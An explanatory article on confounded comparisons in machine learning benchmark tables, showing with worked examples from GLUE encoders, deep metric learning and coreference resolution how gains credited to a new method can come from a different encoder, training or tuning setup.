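# Confounded comparisons in benchmark tables: separating a new method from its architecture and training

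## What a benchmark table shows and what it is used to claim

A confounded comparison is one in which two things differ in more than the feature under study, so nobody can tell which difference produced the result. In machine learning, confounded comparisons often appear in the results tables of research papers. Researchers propose a method, such as a loss function, an extra layer, or a new way of training. They list their system's score beside those of earlier systems and credit the gap to the method. The setup is everything else that affects the score, from the training data to the number of settings the researchers tried before reporting a result. A difference in setup is a confound if it changes together with the method and also affects the score.

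### Benchmarks and scores

A benchmark is a shared test for machine-learning models. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces it to "one simple trick": split the data into a training set and a test set, let builders use the training set however they like, and rank their models on the test set. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four parts: a learning problem that defines what the model must predict, a dataset with a standard split, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Their simple example is MNIST, in which the model identifies the handwritten digit in a small grey image. The metric is accuracy, the share of right answers, so a model with 40 right and 10 wrong has an accuracy of 80% (Google, *Machine Learning Glossary*). Current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST, and researchers regard it as solved.

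A score is an average over test items. For a model f and n items, each with an input x and a correct answer y, the average error is (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x), y), where ℓ is the penalty for an answer. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for this average to fairly estimate how the model would do on new items from the same source. The test data must be independent of the models, the items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

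For models that process text, the best-known benchmark of this kind is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which has nine tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) reported that the average score had risen from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019, compared with 87.1 for briefly trained human annotators. Reported scores for small models are now about 91, but they leave out one task and come from GLUE's development set, a labelled portion that builders may consult while they work. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), which introduced the text model ModernBERT, acknowledges that many researchers consider GLUE saturated but still uses it because it remains one of the most common tests for models of this size.

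### How a system gets its score

Most systems in a GLUE table have two parts. The larger is an encoder, a network that turns input into vectors, lists of numbers that the rest of the system can use. Its builders pretrain it on a huge body of text, typically by hiding some words and training it to guess them. They then add a small task-specific part, such as a layer that labels a sentence "positive" or "negative" from its vector. Finally, they train both parts together on labelled examples of the task, which is called fine-tuning.

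Fine-tuning uses hyperparameters, which are settings that the builders choose and the network does not learn. They include the learning rate (how far each training step moves the network), the batch size (how many examples go into a step) and the number of passes through the data. A single figure in a table can depend on many of these choices. Park, Lee and Kang (2026) present a new text encoder in *UltraBERT*. For each of GLUE's four small tasks, they tried six learning rates, three batch sizes and three training lengths, or 54 combinations. They ran each combination with four random seeds, so one model on one task took 216 training runs. They kept the best development score for each seed and reported the median of the four.

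A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, which determines things including the initial values of the new layer and the order of the examples. The same system gets a different score when the seed changes. *BERT* (2018), which introduced the encoder of that name, reports that fine-tuning the larger model was unstable on small datasets, so the researchers restarted it several times and kept the run that did best on the development set. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) gives averages over five seeds with their spread. Two versions of one encoder, trained on different pretraining text, score 92.03 ± 0.14 and 91.80 ± 0.47 at finding names in text. The gap of 0.23 is about half the spread of the lower-scoring version, which is too small to conclude that either is better.

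### Where the rows come from

A baseline is an earlier system used for comparison. Researchers can fill in its row by running the system themselves or copying its score from an earlier paper, and many tables include both kinds of score.

The main table in *UltraBERT* compares the new encoder with nine families of older ones. Park and colleagues copied the GLUE scores for eight families and measured only the ninth. The scores for seven of the eight come from the papers that introduced those encoders, while BERT's come from a later paper about a different model. For SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test, they copied three scores and measured the rest. They measured every baseline score for retrieval, the task of finding the right document for a query. An appendix lists these sources and reports that when they fine-tuned Ettin, the strongest GLUE baseline, under their own procedure, they came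 within 0.2 points of its published score at both model sizes.

Other tables combine results with more varied origins. *NeoBERT* (2025) takes its six GLUE baselines from six different papers. Its table reports development-set scores, but the source for its BERT row is a table of test-set scores computed by GLUE's server. The table caption in *ModernELECTRA* (2026) states that the English baselines were fine-tuned with the same procedure as the new model and the multilingual baselines with a different one.

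### What "state of the art" asserts

The larger of the two UltraBERT models averages 91.0 on GLUE, compared with 90.8 for Ettin. Park and colleagues claim the state of the art, meaning the best result so far, on both classification and retrieval. Oh (2026), in *Position*, found that the phrase "state of the art" often appears in more than 30% of the abstracts of papers accepted at major conferences. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, calls it "a relation, not a property", because whether a system qualifies depends on the dataset, split, metric, preprocessing, budget and date.

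Oh argues that readers take the phrase to imply not only a higher average but also a meaningful gap, wins on most of the tasks, and a ranking that would survive removing a few datasets. Oh tested these additional expectations on pairs of top models from ten public leaderboards. The share of pairs that failed at least one test ranged from 39% on a 57-subject exam for language models to 75% on a time-series forecasting benchmark.

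UltraBERT's GLUE lead is weak by the same standard. It is ahead on three of the eight tasks, behind on four and level on one. The lead disappears without RTE, a small task about whether one sentence follows from another, where UltraBERT is 1.1 points ahead. The lead is also no larger than the difference between Ettin's published score and the rerun. Margins elsewhere in the table are much larger, such as 8.4 points on code retrieval, and seed noise is unlikely to explain those.

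### Which system won, and why

A large, steady lead in a benchmark table shows which complete system scored higher, but not whether the named method is the reason. The scores may be all an engineer needs to choose an encoder to install, but a researcher deciding whether to build the method into another system needs to know the cause. Several differences between UltraBERT and Ettin could explain their scores. UltraBERT had a different schedule of training text and accepts inputs four times as long. Its builders cut it down from a larger model and trained it to imitate that model's predictions. It also uses the new method, which hides 5% of the words in some training sequences and 50% in others, and gives each group its own output layer, or head, for guessing the hidden words.

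To find the cause, researchers usually run an ablation, in which they remove or replace one component, run the system again, and measure the change. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), the term's use for technical systems goes back to Newell, who proposed removing parts of a modular system to learn what each contributed; researchers now apply it loosely to almost any experiment meant to show an improvement. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes two basic designs, leaving one component out of the full system and replacing it with a simpler alternative. With either design, the result holds for that benchmark but does not establish that the component would help on another one, or that the components act independently.

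Park and colleagues ran such an experiment on their smaller encoder, keeping the architecture, text mixture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into units) fixed. They used BEIR as their retrieval benchmark.

| Encoder | GLUE | BEIR |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of words hidden, one head | 89.5 | 43.5 |
| 5% and 50% hidden, shared head | 88.9 | 44.7 |
| 5% and 50% hidden, separate heads | 89.4 | 45.1 |
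| Finished UltraBERT, same size | 89.5 | 45.2 |
| Ettin, same size | 88.9 | 42.4 |

Separate heads add 0.5 points on GLUE and 0.4 on BEIR. But the ordinary encoder in the top row, with one head and one masking rate, already matches the finished system on GLUE and beats Ettin by the same 0.6 points, so the GLUE lead over Ettin does not require separate heads. That encoder was trained on more text than the finished system, five trillion tokens against two, though Park and colleagues found that scores at this masking rate level off by about three trillion. The mixture of masking rates and the separate heads improve retrieval with almost no loss on GLUE, which is the purpose the researchers give for them. A reader who had only the main table could easily have credited the new heads with the GLUE lead as well.

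### A ladder of claims

Qiu, writing about image processing in August 2026, sorts papers' claims into five steps, each of which needs new evidence. The right-hand column below shows how each step applies to a results table.

| Claim | What it asserts | What it needs besides the printed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | The system's outputs obtain the stated score | Correct scoring |
| Comparative | The method beats named baselines under matched conditions | Evidence that the conditions match |
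| Mechanistic | The gain comes from the proposed idea and not from confounds | Ablations, or the earlier method rerun in the new setup |
| Generalization | The gain survives relevant shifts and independent tests | New data and other benchmarks |
| Problem progress | The real task goes better, or people understand it better | Evidence from the intended use |

Qiu judges that a leaderboard normally establishes "at most the first two". Qiu writes a score as S(F; B, Π, T, C), where F is the system, B the benchmark, Π the evaluation protocol, T the procedure for tuning and selecting the model, and C the resources its builders could spend. A fair comparison of two systems holds B, Π, T and C fixed. A table with rows from six papers usually omits T and C, so a reader can accept every number in it and still have no grounds for the comparative claim.

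The steps of the ladder do not always depend on one another. A system may keep its lead on fresh data while nobody knows which part of it is responsible, so the generalization claim can be supported without the mechanistic one. Freiesleben and Zezulka also draw somewhat stronger conclusions from scores than Qiu does. They hold that a benchmark which meets their three conditions can support a ranking of models and even the conclusion that some algorithm or architecture leads to lower error on that problem. The ranking does follow, but the conclusion about an algorithm or architecture seems to require also that the competing models be alike in other respects. The three conditions cannot ensure this because they all concern the test data.

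### An old and widespread problem

In 2021, *Are We Learning Yet?* by Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers that had each examined how some part of machine learning evaluates its methods, and sorted the faults into failures of internal and external validity. Internal validity is whether the comparison on a single benchmark is sound, and external validity is whether the result carries over to other benchmarks or to the broader task the benchmark stands for. A confounded comparison is a failure of internal validity, so its result is flawed even on the original benchmark.

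The same pattern appeared in several fields. In deep metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together, several teams reran published methods with the same architecture, optimizer, image augmentation and tuning budget. With these held equal, the best methods differed marginally at most, and the teams traced most of the apparent progress to newer encoders and unequal tuning. Liao and colleagues found very similar results for semi-supervised learning, graph neural networks, domain generalization and image-generating networks. In recommender systems, well-tuned matrix factorization, a simple older technique, beat all the newer methods. In document retrieval, a non-neural method from 2004 beat every neural method developed through 2019.

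One example comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. Researchers had considered an algorithm called PPO better than its predecessor, TRPO, but PPO's code also contained refinements that had little to do with the algorithm, such as better initial values and rescaled rewards. TRPO performed better when only it had the refinements, and PPO performed better when both or neither had them. The new algorithm therefore helped, but less than the refinements did.

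These findings cover systems from 2021 and earlier, and the surveys behind them were mostly designed to find problems. They show that the fault recurs across fields, but not what share of papers have it. Researchers had also worried that years of reusing the same test sets would produce models fitted to those sets, but Liao and colleagues found little or no sign of this on popular benchmarks.

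## How a gap between two scores divides into method and setup

*On "Scientific Debt" in NLP* (Nityasya, Wibowo et al., 2023) compares research on pretrained language models to a flawed drug trial. Patients take drug A ten times a day and drug B twice a day, and drug A works better. Doctors still do not know whether drug A would work as well at a lower dose, or whether drug B would match it at a higher one. Drug A might even be better at low doses and drug B at high doses. In a results table, the method corresponds to the drug and the setup to the dose. A new model often has a new training objective, but it also tends to have more training text, more parameters and better settings than its rivals.

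### The missing score

Write m for the method and c for the setup, with m0 and c0 for the old ones and m1 and c1 for the new ones. Let f(m, c) be the average score that a system would get over many training runs. A single run scores f(m, c) + ε, where ε is noise from the random seed. Leaving the noise aside, the gap in a published table is f(m1, c1) − f(m0, c0). Subtracting f(m0, c1) and adding it back leaves the total unchanged but splits it in two:

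f(m1, c1) − f(m0, c0) = [f(m1, c1) − f(m0, c1)] + [f(m0, c1) − f(m0, c0)]

The left-hand bracket is the method effect in the new setup, the change in score from swapping the method while everything else stays fixed. The right-hand bracket is the setup effect on the old method, or how much the old method would gain from the new encoder, data and settings. Both brackets contain the controlled baseline f(m0, c1), which is the score of the old method in the new setup. A table that copies its baselines from earlier papers does not include this score.

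Here is an invented example in which the encoder is the only part of the setup that changes.

| | Old encoder | New encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 70 | 78 |
| New method | 71 | 80 |

The paper reports 70 for the baseline and 80 for the new method, so readers see a 10-point improvement. The baseline scores 78 when it uses the same new encoder, so the encoder accounts for 8 of those points and the method for 2.

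Now suppose that the old method scores 82 with the new encoder. The new encoder then raises the old method's score by 12 points, and switching to the new method lowers it by 2, so anyone who has the new encoder would do better with the old method. The paper would still report 70 for the old method and 80 for the new one, so readers couldn't distinguish this case from the first using those two rows.

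Something similar seems to have happened with ModernBERT. Its developers reported that it beat an older encoder, DeBERTaV3, but did not disclose their training text in detail. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* trained a French ModernBERT on the same text as an existing French DeBERTaV3. The older design scored higher on all five tasks, by 0.3 to 1.7 points, though the smallest lead is within the spread between seeds. The original comparison was in English, so the French result is not an exact substitute for the missing score, but it does show that a new design can lead a published table and still score lower than an older one when both are trained on the same data.

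A rerun may also match only part of the setup. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a speed test of two language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, run on different versions of vLLM, the software that executes them. It treats the result as evidence that the two complete systems behaved differently, but not as an estimate of the effect of architecture. A second test used the same vLLM version for both. The models still differed in training, size and tokenizer, so the remaining gap combined the effect of architecture with the effects of those differences.

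### When the method effect depends on the setup

In the first invented table, the new method adds 2 points with the new encoder but only 1 with the old one. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

[f(m1, c1) − f(m0, c1)] − [f(m1, c0) − f(m0, c0)] = (80 − 78) − (71 − 70) = 1

Because the encoder and the method interact, there is more than one correct way to divide the 10 points. Changing the encoder first attributes 8 points to the encoder and 2 to the method. Changing the method first attributes 1 to the method and 9 to the encoder. A third option is to report 1 for the method, 8 for the encoder and 1 for their interaction. The relevant figure for the method is 2 points for a team that already uses the new encoder and 1 point for a team that must keep the old one.

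Social scientists have long used the same arithmetic. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace it to the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa. In 1955 she split the difference between two populations' death rates into a part due to their make-up, such as age, and a part due to differences in death rates within each group. She also gave a version with a separate interaction term. Her two-part version averages over the two possible reference populations, which in the invented example would give 1.5 points to the method and 8.5 to the encoder. Because demographers have the death rates for each age group, they can calculate what one population's death rate would be with the other's age structure. Readers of a benchmark table usually need another training run to get the missing score.

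If the controlled baseline scores 82, the new method scores 1 point higher than the old one with the old encoder and 2 points lower with the new encoder, an interaction of −3 points. Which method is better then depends on the encoder.

Interactions can be much larger than this. Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, re-examined a method for detecting epileptic seizures in EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Its developers, Dani and Liebe, further trained the last block of a pretrained encoder on unlabelled recordings from the target dataset. They reported gains of 36.2 points for the BIOT encoder and 29.5 for CBraMod, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

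Johny and Sankoorikal found that, by default, the released code used the pretrained encoder for the baseline but started the adapted system from random weights. On the two test patients, BIOT with random weights happened to beat the pretrained BIOT by 35.8 points without any adaptation, almost the whole reported gain. That advantage disappeared when they rotated the test patients. When both systems started from pretrained weights, the gain for BIOT was −0.6 points (95% interval −3.8 to +2.6).

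For CBraMod, the effect of adaptation also depended on how the classifier read the encoder. The released code took its input from a layer built to reconstruct the EEG signal, and it left dropout on, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Johny and Sankoorikal instead read the encoder's own output with dropout off. These are the scores with pretrained weights in both rows:

| | Released readout | Corrected readout |
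|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 65.36 | 92.00 |
| Adaptation | 74.04 | 92.02 |

Adaptation adds 8.7 points with the released readout and essentially nothing with the corrected one. It also retrains the reconstruction layer, so the gain may come from partly repairing a problem that the corrected readout avoids. Some uncertainty remains about the original result because Johny and Sankoorikal chose the corrected readout after the fact, and none of their configurations reproduced the whole original table.

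An interaction can also reverse the order of established methods. In *A Controlled Reevaluation of Coreference Resolution Models*, Porada, Zou and Cheung (2024) compared several methods for finding which phrases in a text refer to the same person or thing, using a smaller and a larger version of one encoder. LingMess, the newest of the encoder-based methods, led C2F, the oldest, by 2.2 points on the smaller version and 0.9 on the larger. Another method, S2E, was 1.3 points ahead of C2F on the smaller version but 0.3 behind on the larger. The 0.3 alone would be weak evidence of a reversal, but when they tuned every method over the same range of settings on the larger encoder, S2E fell 0.7 behind, a difference that passed a significance test at the 10% level. Training length can matter as well as size. In reruns by Nityasya and colleagues, BERT's lead over a left-to-right model shrank from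 2.6 points to 0.5 when both trained for a fifth as long.

Some interactions arise only from the scale used for the scores. For example, a method that always removes a tenth of errors adds 3 points to a score of 70 but only 2 to a score of 80. *Mosquito acoustic identification at unseen recording sites* (2026) addresses this problem by dividing each effect by its baseline score. The study found that a rebalancing step helped weak encoders and hurt strong ones. Rescaling cannot turn a gain into a loss, so this is better evidence of an interaction than a gain that only shrinks. An interaction is also noisier than a gap between two scores, because it combines four. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ for a gap and 2σ for an interaction.

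### Why more rows do not help

Benchmark tables usually have many more than two rows, but the extra baselines cannot separate the method's effect from the encoder's if each method appears with only one encoder.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) reprints a table from a 2017 paper on deep metric learning and adds a column showing the architecture behind each score. Seven earlier methods used GoogleNet or Inception-BN, two older image networks, and scored between 62.5 and 69.5, with an average of 66.1. The 2017 paper's new loss function, Margin, scored 72.7 and was the only method to use the newer ResNet50.

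Let a be the advantage of Margin over an average earlier method, and b the advantage of ResNet50 over the older networks. Even if the two do not interact, we can learn only their sum from the table, a + b = 6.6. Margin might add 6.6 points and ResNet50 nothing, or the reverse. Margin might also lower the score by 2 points while ResNet50 raises it by 8.6. All of these fit the table equally well. Seventy more methods on GoogleNet would improve the estimate of the 66.1 but leave the split as uncertain as before. Statisticians call this perfect collinearity. The column that marks the new method is identical to the column that marks the new network, so no calculation can separate their effects.

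A single row testing one of the earlier losses on ResNet50, or Margin on GoogleNet, would be more useful than all seventy. It would compare two losses on the same network and so measure the effect of the method there, though the effect could differ on the other network. The table does allow some comparisons between the older methods. N-pairs and LiftedStruct scored 67.7 and 62.5, both on Inception-BN, so the choice of network does not explain that gap, though differences in tuning might.

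### The omitted-variable formula

In a large collection of results, the overlap between method and encoder is often only partial. Newer methods mostly use newer encoders, but there are exceptions on both sides. Someone might then run a regression across the rows, with the score as the outcome and the method as the explanatory variable. If the regression leaves out the encoder, it gives

estimated effect = true effect + γ × δ

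where γ is the effect of the confound on the score with the method held fixed, and δ is the association between the confound and the method. When the method is a yes-or-no variable and there are no other variables in the regression, δ is simply a difference in averages, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows. For an encoder, it is the share of new-method rows that use the new encoder minus the share of old-method rows that do. Economists call the product γ × δ omitted-variable bias. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician David Cox named the result Cochran's formula, after work from 1938, and a special case appeared in 1925.

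Take ten invented rows in which the new method always adds 2 points and the new encoder always adds 8.

| | Old encoder | New encoder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 4 rows at 70 | 1 row at 78 | 71.6 |
| New method | 1 row at 72 | 4 rows at 80 | 78.4 |

The averages differ by 6.8 points, more than three times the true effect of 2. The new encoder appears in 80% of the new-method rows and 20% of the old-method rows, so δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The formula gives 2 + 8 × 0.6 = 6.8. Adding the encoder to the regression recovers the true effect, because both methods appear with both encoders.

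If every new-method row used the new encoder and every old-method row the old one, δ would be 1 and the estimate would be 2 + 8 = 10. This is the published gap from the first example, and adding the encoder to the regression would no longer help. Even where the overlap is partial, a regression corrects only for the confounds that someone recorded. Encoders are usually easy to look up, but the number of settings each team tried often is not. The formula also treats the method effect as the same on every encoder. If the effect varies, a regression that includes the encoder but no interaction term gives a weighted average of the effects on different encoders.

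### Which way the bias runs

The bias has the same sign as γδ, a rule that *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) illustrates with wages and experience. It inflates the new method's estimated effect when the confound raises scores and is more common among new-method rows. Both conditions usually hold in machine learning, because encoders, training data and recipes improve over time, and researchers with the newest method can also use the newest versions of these. For example, Porada and colleagues note that an early version of C2F trained for 20 passes through the data, while LingMess trained for 129.

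Incentives have the same effect. Nityasya and colleagues note that researchers with limited computing power have more reason to spend it on their own method than on tuning the baselines. Researchers also choose which baselines to include. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) reviewed papers on feature selection, the task of choosing which input variables a model should use, and found that new methods won less often when papers included more baselines or datasets. If winning means beating every baseline, some decline is expected anyway, so the pattern does not prove that researchers picked weak baselines.

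More direct evidence comes from machine learning on graphs, which are networks of linked items. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract results from 885 papers. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method's score was significantly lower than a score another paper had already published for it. To gauge how much this mattered, Ritzert replaced the reported scores with the best ones in the collection. In 38.5% of cases, the replacement closed at least half the gap to the best result on the dataset.

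The 67.1% figure probably overstates the problem. It counts a paper even if only one of its dozens of scores is low, and the best of many published scores will be high partly by luck. Ritzert also did not correct for the number of comparisons, and acknowledges that the collection may mix results from incompatible tests. The share of individual results below an earlier published value was much smaller, at most 29.6% on any dataset.

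The bias can also favor the old method. In the first invented table, suppose a small laboratory can afford only the old encoder. It compares its new method, which scores 71, with a published system that combines the old method with the new encoder and scores 78. The new method appears to be 7 points worse, although it improves the score on both encoders. A reviewer who saw only those two scores might reject a useful idea. Testing both methods in the same setup does not always remove this risk, since a training recipe developed for the old method may suit it better than the new one.

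A bias in the setup can strengthen a conclusion when it favors the losing model. The French ModernBERT trained on about one trillion tokens, going through the shared text roughly three times, while the older design went through it once. Any benefit from the extra training would have gone to ModernBERT, but the older design still scored higher, so the difference in training cannot easily explain the result.

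## Different encoders under the methods being compared

A stronger encoder tends to raise the score of almost any method built on it, because the method can only use the vectors that the encoder supplies. If an encoder places photographs of the same bird species close together, even a crude rule for comparing vectors will match most birds correctly, and a better rule can correct only the few mistakes that remain. If the encoder mixes the species up, both rules will make more mistakes.

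A scan of a tissue slide is too large for a network to process whole, so researchers cut it into patches, run an encoder on each patch, and use an aggregation method to combine the resulting vectors into one diagnosis. *Prediction of molecular subtypes for endometrial cancer based on hierarchical foundation model* compared several aggregation methods using both a ResNet50 pretrained on ordinary photographs and UNI, an encoder built for pathology. All of the methods did better with UNI.

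A strong encoder can also hide differences between methods. *Learning Where to Focus* (2026) tested a new encoder with four aggregation methods on distinguishing two lung cancers. Scores ranged from 94.4 to 97.7, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal from any patch, scored 95.3. It scored 68.6 with a weaker encoder of the same size, though that figure comes from another team's paper. For this reason, *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026) keeps the encoder fixed within each comparison and repeats the comparison with a second encoder.

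### Why the newest method has the newest encoder

Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju noted in *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (2019) that most metric learning teams tested a new method only on the best network available at the time. As a result, older methods appear in benchmark tables with older networks.

The same thing is happening now in visual place recognition, in which a system works out where a photograph was taken by finding matching photographs of known places. According to *Evaluation of Visual Place Recognition Methods for Image Pair Retrieval* (2026), these systems often used ResNets as their encoders, and many now use DINOv2, which was pretrained on 142 million images. *What Should Visual Place Recognition Be Invariant To?* (2026) lists the settings of eleven systems. Three use ResNets and eight use DINOv2 in three sizes. Their training data differ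 too, and the vectors that describe each photograph contain from 1,024 to 49,152 numbers. Two of the systems, BoQ and SALAD, share an encoder and a training set, which makes them much easier to compare, but BoQ's vectors are 45% longer.

### Metric learning before and after training

Researchers first analyzed this confound in detail in deep metric learning. Most methods in this field are loss functions, formulas for the penalty that training tries to reduce. A common test is CUB200, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Researchers train on half of the species and test on the other half. Recall@1 is the share of test photographs whose nearest neighbour, by distance between vectors, shows the same species.

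In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) measured the Recall@1 of encoders before any metric learning, with only standard pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Encoder | CUB200 (birds) | Cars196 (cars) | Stanford Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 41.1 | 33.9 | 45.2 |
| Inception-BN | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| ResNet50 | 48.7 | 43.5 | 52.9 |

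ResNet50 starts 7.6 points ahead of GoogleNet on birds and 9.6 ahead on cars. Musgrave and colleagues think this head start probably produced much of the gain claimed in a widely cited 2017 paper. Their description fits the Margin paper from the previous section, though they do not name the paper.

A head start before training may not survive training, however. On cars, training lifted Inception-BN from 43 to between 65 and 75, depending on the loss, and an early gap of 10 points could easily shrink or grow along the way. The way to find out is to train the competing methods on the same encoder. Fehérvári and colleagues did this for most of the twelve methods they studied, once with Inception-BN and once with ResNet50. Here are their CUB200 results for Margin and an older loss, N-pairs:

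| | Published scores | Both on Inception-BN | Both on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-pairs | 45.4 (GoogleNet) | 53.7 | 56.1 |
| Margin | 63.6 (ResNet50) | 51.3 | 59.6 |
| Margin's lead | 18.2 | −2.4 | 3.5 |

Most of the published lead disappears when the two losses use the same encoder. Margin then does better than the other loss on ResNet50 but worse on Inception-BN, an interaction of 5.9 points. The rerun does not report the spread between seeds, so the smaller leads are uncertain.

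Eleven methods have scores on both encoders, though for one the second encoder was a smaller ResNet. Eight gained 2.4 to 8.3 points from the switch, and three lost 1.2 to 2.7. Fehérvári and colleagues write that most methods gained very little or got worse and that Margin was the only exception. That seems too pessimistic, since three other methods gained more than 5 points. But the three losses show that "almost any method" has exceptions, even for an encoder that researchers generally regard as an upgrade.

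### Embedding size

A metric-learning system's final output for an image is a vector called an embedding, whose size is a design choice that varies between systems. In the published CUB200 results that Fehérvári and colleagues collected, N-pairs used 64 dimensions, Margin used 128, and three other losses used 512. An earlier paper had reported that the size made no difference, and many researchers took this as a reason not to worry about it.

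Musgrave and colleagues tested the effect of embedding length alone by compressing the output of the pretrained Inception-BN to either 128 or 512 numbers, with no further training. The longer embedding scored 0.5 points higher on birds, 3.6 on cars and 3.5 on products. The last two differences are as large as many improvements that papers claim for a new loss.

After training, the effect of embedding size seems to depend on the loss. Fehérvári and colleagues found that N-pairs did no better with larger embeddings. Ranked List Loss had a published score of 57.4 with 512 dimensions and scored 51.4 in their rerun with 64, but they had also removed some extra layers and tuning steps, so the 6-point difference is not all due to size. Musgrave and colleagues' trained systems also score much higher with 512 dimensions than with 128, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because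 each 512-dimensional embedding joins the outputs of four separately trained networks.

### What was left of the progress

For their main experiment, Musgrave and colleagues trained models with 13 losses, and trained one of those losses again with a special rule for picking training pairs. All the models used Inception-BN, 128-dimensional embeddings, the same image cropping and the same batch size. The researchers ran the same search for good settings for every loss, then trained with each one ten times and averaged the results. The table shows two losses from 2006, the Margin loss, and whichever newer loss did best on each dataset.

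| Loss | CUB200 | Cars196 | Stanford Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (2006) | 59.7 | 69.8 | 69.3 |
| Triplet (2006) | 55.8 | 65.7 | 67.3 |
| Margin (2017) | 54.8 | 68.2 | 65.8 |
| Best newer loss | 60.2 | 74.7 | 71.7 |

Papers had often reported improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss. In these reruns, the best newer loss is ahead by 0.4 points on birds, 4.9 on cars and 2.3 on products. The largest lead is a 7% improvement, and picking the best newer loss separately for each dataset favors the newer losses. Musgrave and colleagues call the progress "marginal at best". That is fair for birds, where the lead is about the size of the uncertainty in each score, but it seems a little harsh for cars, where the lead is far larger than the variation between runs.

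Different encoders were one reason for the inflated claims. Another was that many papers copied very low scores for the two 2006 losses, which apparently came from a poor implementation. The experiment changed the encoder, embedding size, cropping and tuning together, so we can't use it to determine how much each contributed.

It also used only one encoder. Margin scored below the contrastive loss on all three datasets, but in the other team's reruns it gained more from ResNet50 than any other loss, so this result may not hold with ResNet50.

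Two teams can use the same encoder and still rank methods differently. On Stanford Online Products with Inception-BN, Fehérvári and colleagues found Margin 6.4 points ahead of N-pairs, while Musgrave and colleagues found it 4.1 points behind. The teams used different embedding sizes, batch sizes and tuning, and any of these could have reversed the order.

Some later papers have taken up the practice. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) reruns a few rival losses with its own encoder, cropping and embedding size. It acknowledges that a full check would cover all recent losses. *Variance & Greediness* (2026) trains every loss it compares on top of the same frozen image encoder.

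### Coreference resolution: five systems and four language models

Given the sentence "Ana phoned her brother because he had the keys", a coreference system should group "Ana" with "her", and "her brother" with "he". Such systems are usually tested on OntoNotes and scored by CoNLL F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a system's groups match those of human annotators.

Porada and colleagues chose five systems, each of which had reported the best result to date when it came out.

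| System | How it works | Language model | Published test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2F (2018) | Filters out unlikely phrases, then scores the remaining ones in pairs | BERT-large | 76.9 |
| S2E (2021) | Like C2F, but represents a phrase by its first and last tokens only | Longformer-large | 80.3 |
| WLC (2021) | Links single words, each of which stands for a phrase | RoBERTa-large | 81.0 |
| LingMess (2023) | Extends S2E with more scoring layers | Longformer-large | 81.4 |
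| Link-Append (2023) | Writes out the links as text, sentence by sentence | mT5-XXL | 83.3 |

C2F and LingMess are 4.5 points apart but use different encoders, so the gap may not be due only to five years of better methods. The C2F row reports a 2019 version in which another team paired the method with BERT; the original did not fine-tune an encoder. S2E and LingMess share an encoder, so the encoder cannot explain the 1.1 points between them, though training length might.

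Porada and colleagues rewrote all five systems in one code base and came within 0.2 points of every published score. The close match matters because a careless rewrite could have weakened some systems and not others. They could only run the released Link-Append model because they lacked the computing power to train a model with 13 billion parameters.

They then put the same encoder, DeBERTa-large, under the first four systems. As the previous section mentioned, LingMess's lead over C2F was now 0.9 points. Next they also gave each system the same choice of training lengths and scoring-layer sizes, and let C2F train on longer stretches of text. The lead fell to 0.5. These are the scores after both steps:

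| System | OntoNotes | OntoGUM | GAP | Memory (GB) | Time per document (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2F | 81.2 | 66.9 | 78.1 | 8.7 | 129 |
| S2E | 80.5 | 65.9 | 79.9 | 2.7 | 45 |
| WLC | 81.1 | 65.8 | 78.8 | 2.8 | 47 |
| LingMess | 81.7 | 66.4 | 79.4 | 3.1 | 82 |

Subtracting 0.5 from 4.5 and crediting 4 points to the encoder would be wrong. The published scores are from the OntoNotes test set, while the new ones are from its development set, which contains different documents and which researchers use to choose settings. The last step also changed more than the encoder. Porada and colleagues conclude that stronger language models explain most of the progress reported over five years, though some of it remains without them. The evidence supports this as a rough judgement but not as an exact share.

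The remaining 0.5-point difference may well be real. The differences between LingMess and each of the other three systems are significant at the 10% level, although such a test accounts for variation between documents, not between training runs.

OntoGUM contains 213 documents from other genres, annotated under the same guidelines. C2F, the oldest system, did best on it, but this again depends on the encoder. With the smaller version of DeBERTa, C2F came last, at 63.5 against 64.3 for LingMess. C2F also came last on GAP, a test of pronouns in Wikipedia articles. So the OntoGUM result is a reason not to assume that newer systems generalize better, but it doesn't prove that the oldest one does.

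The newer designs also have benefits that F1 does not measure. In the controlled comparison, S2E needs less than a third of C2F's memory and about a third of its time. Saving memory was one of the reasons for proposing S2E.

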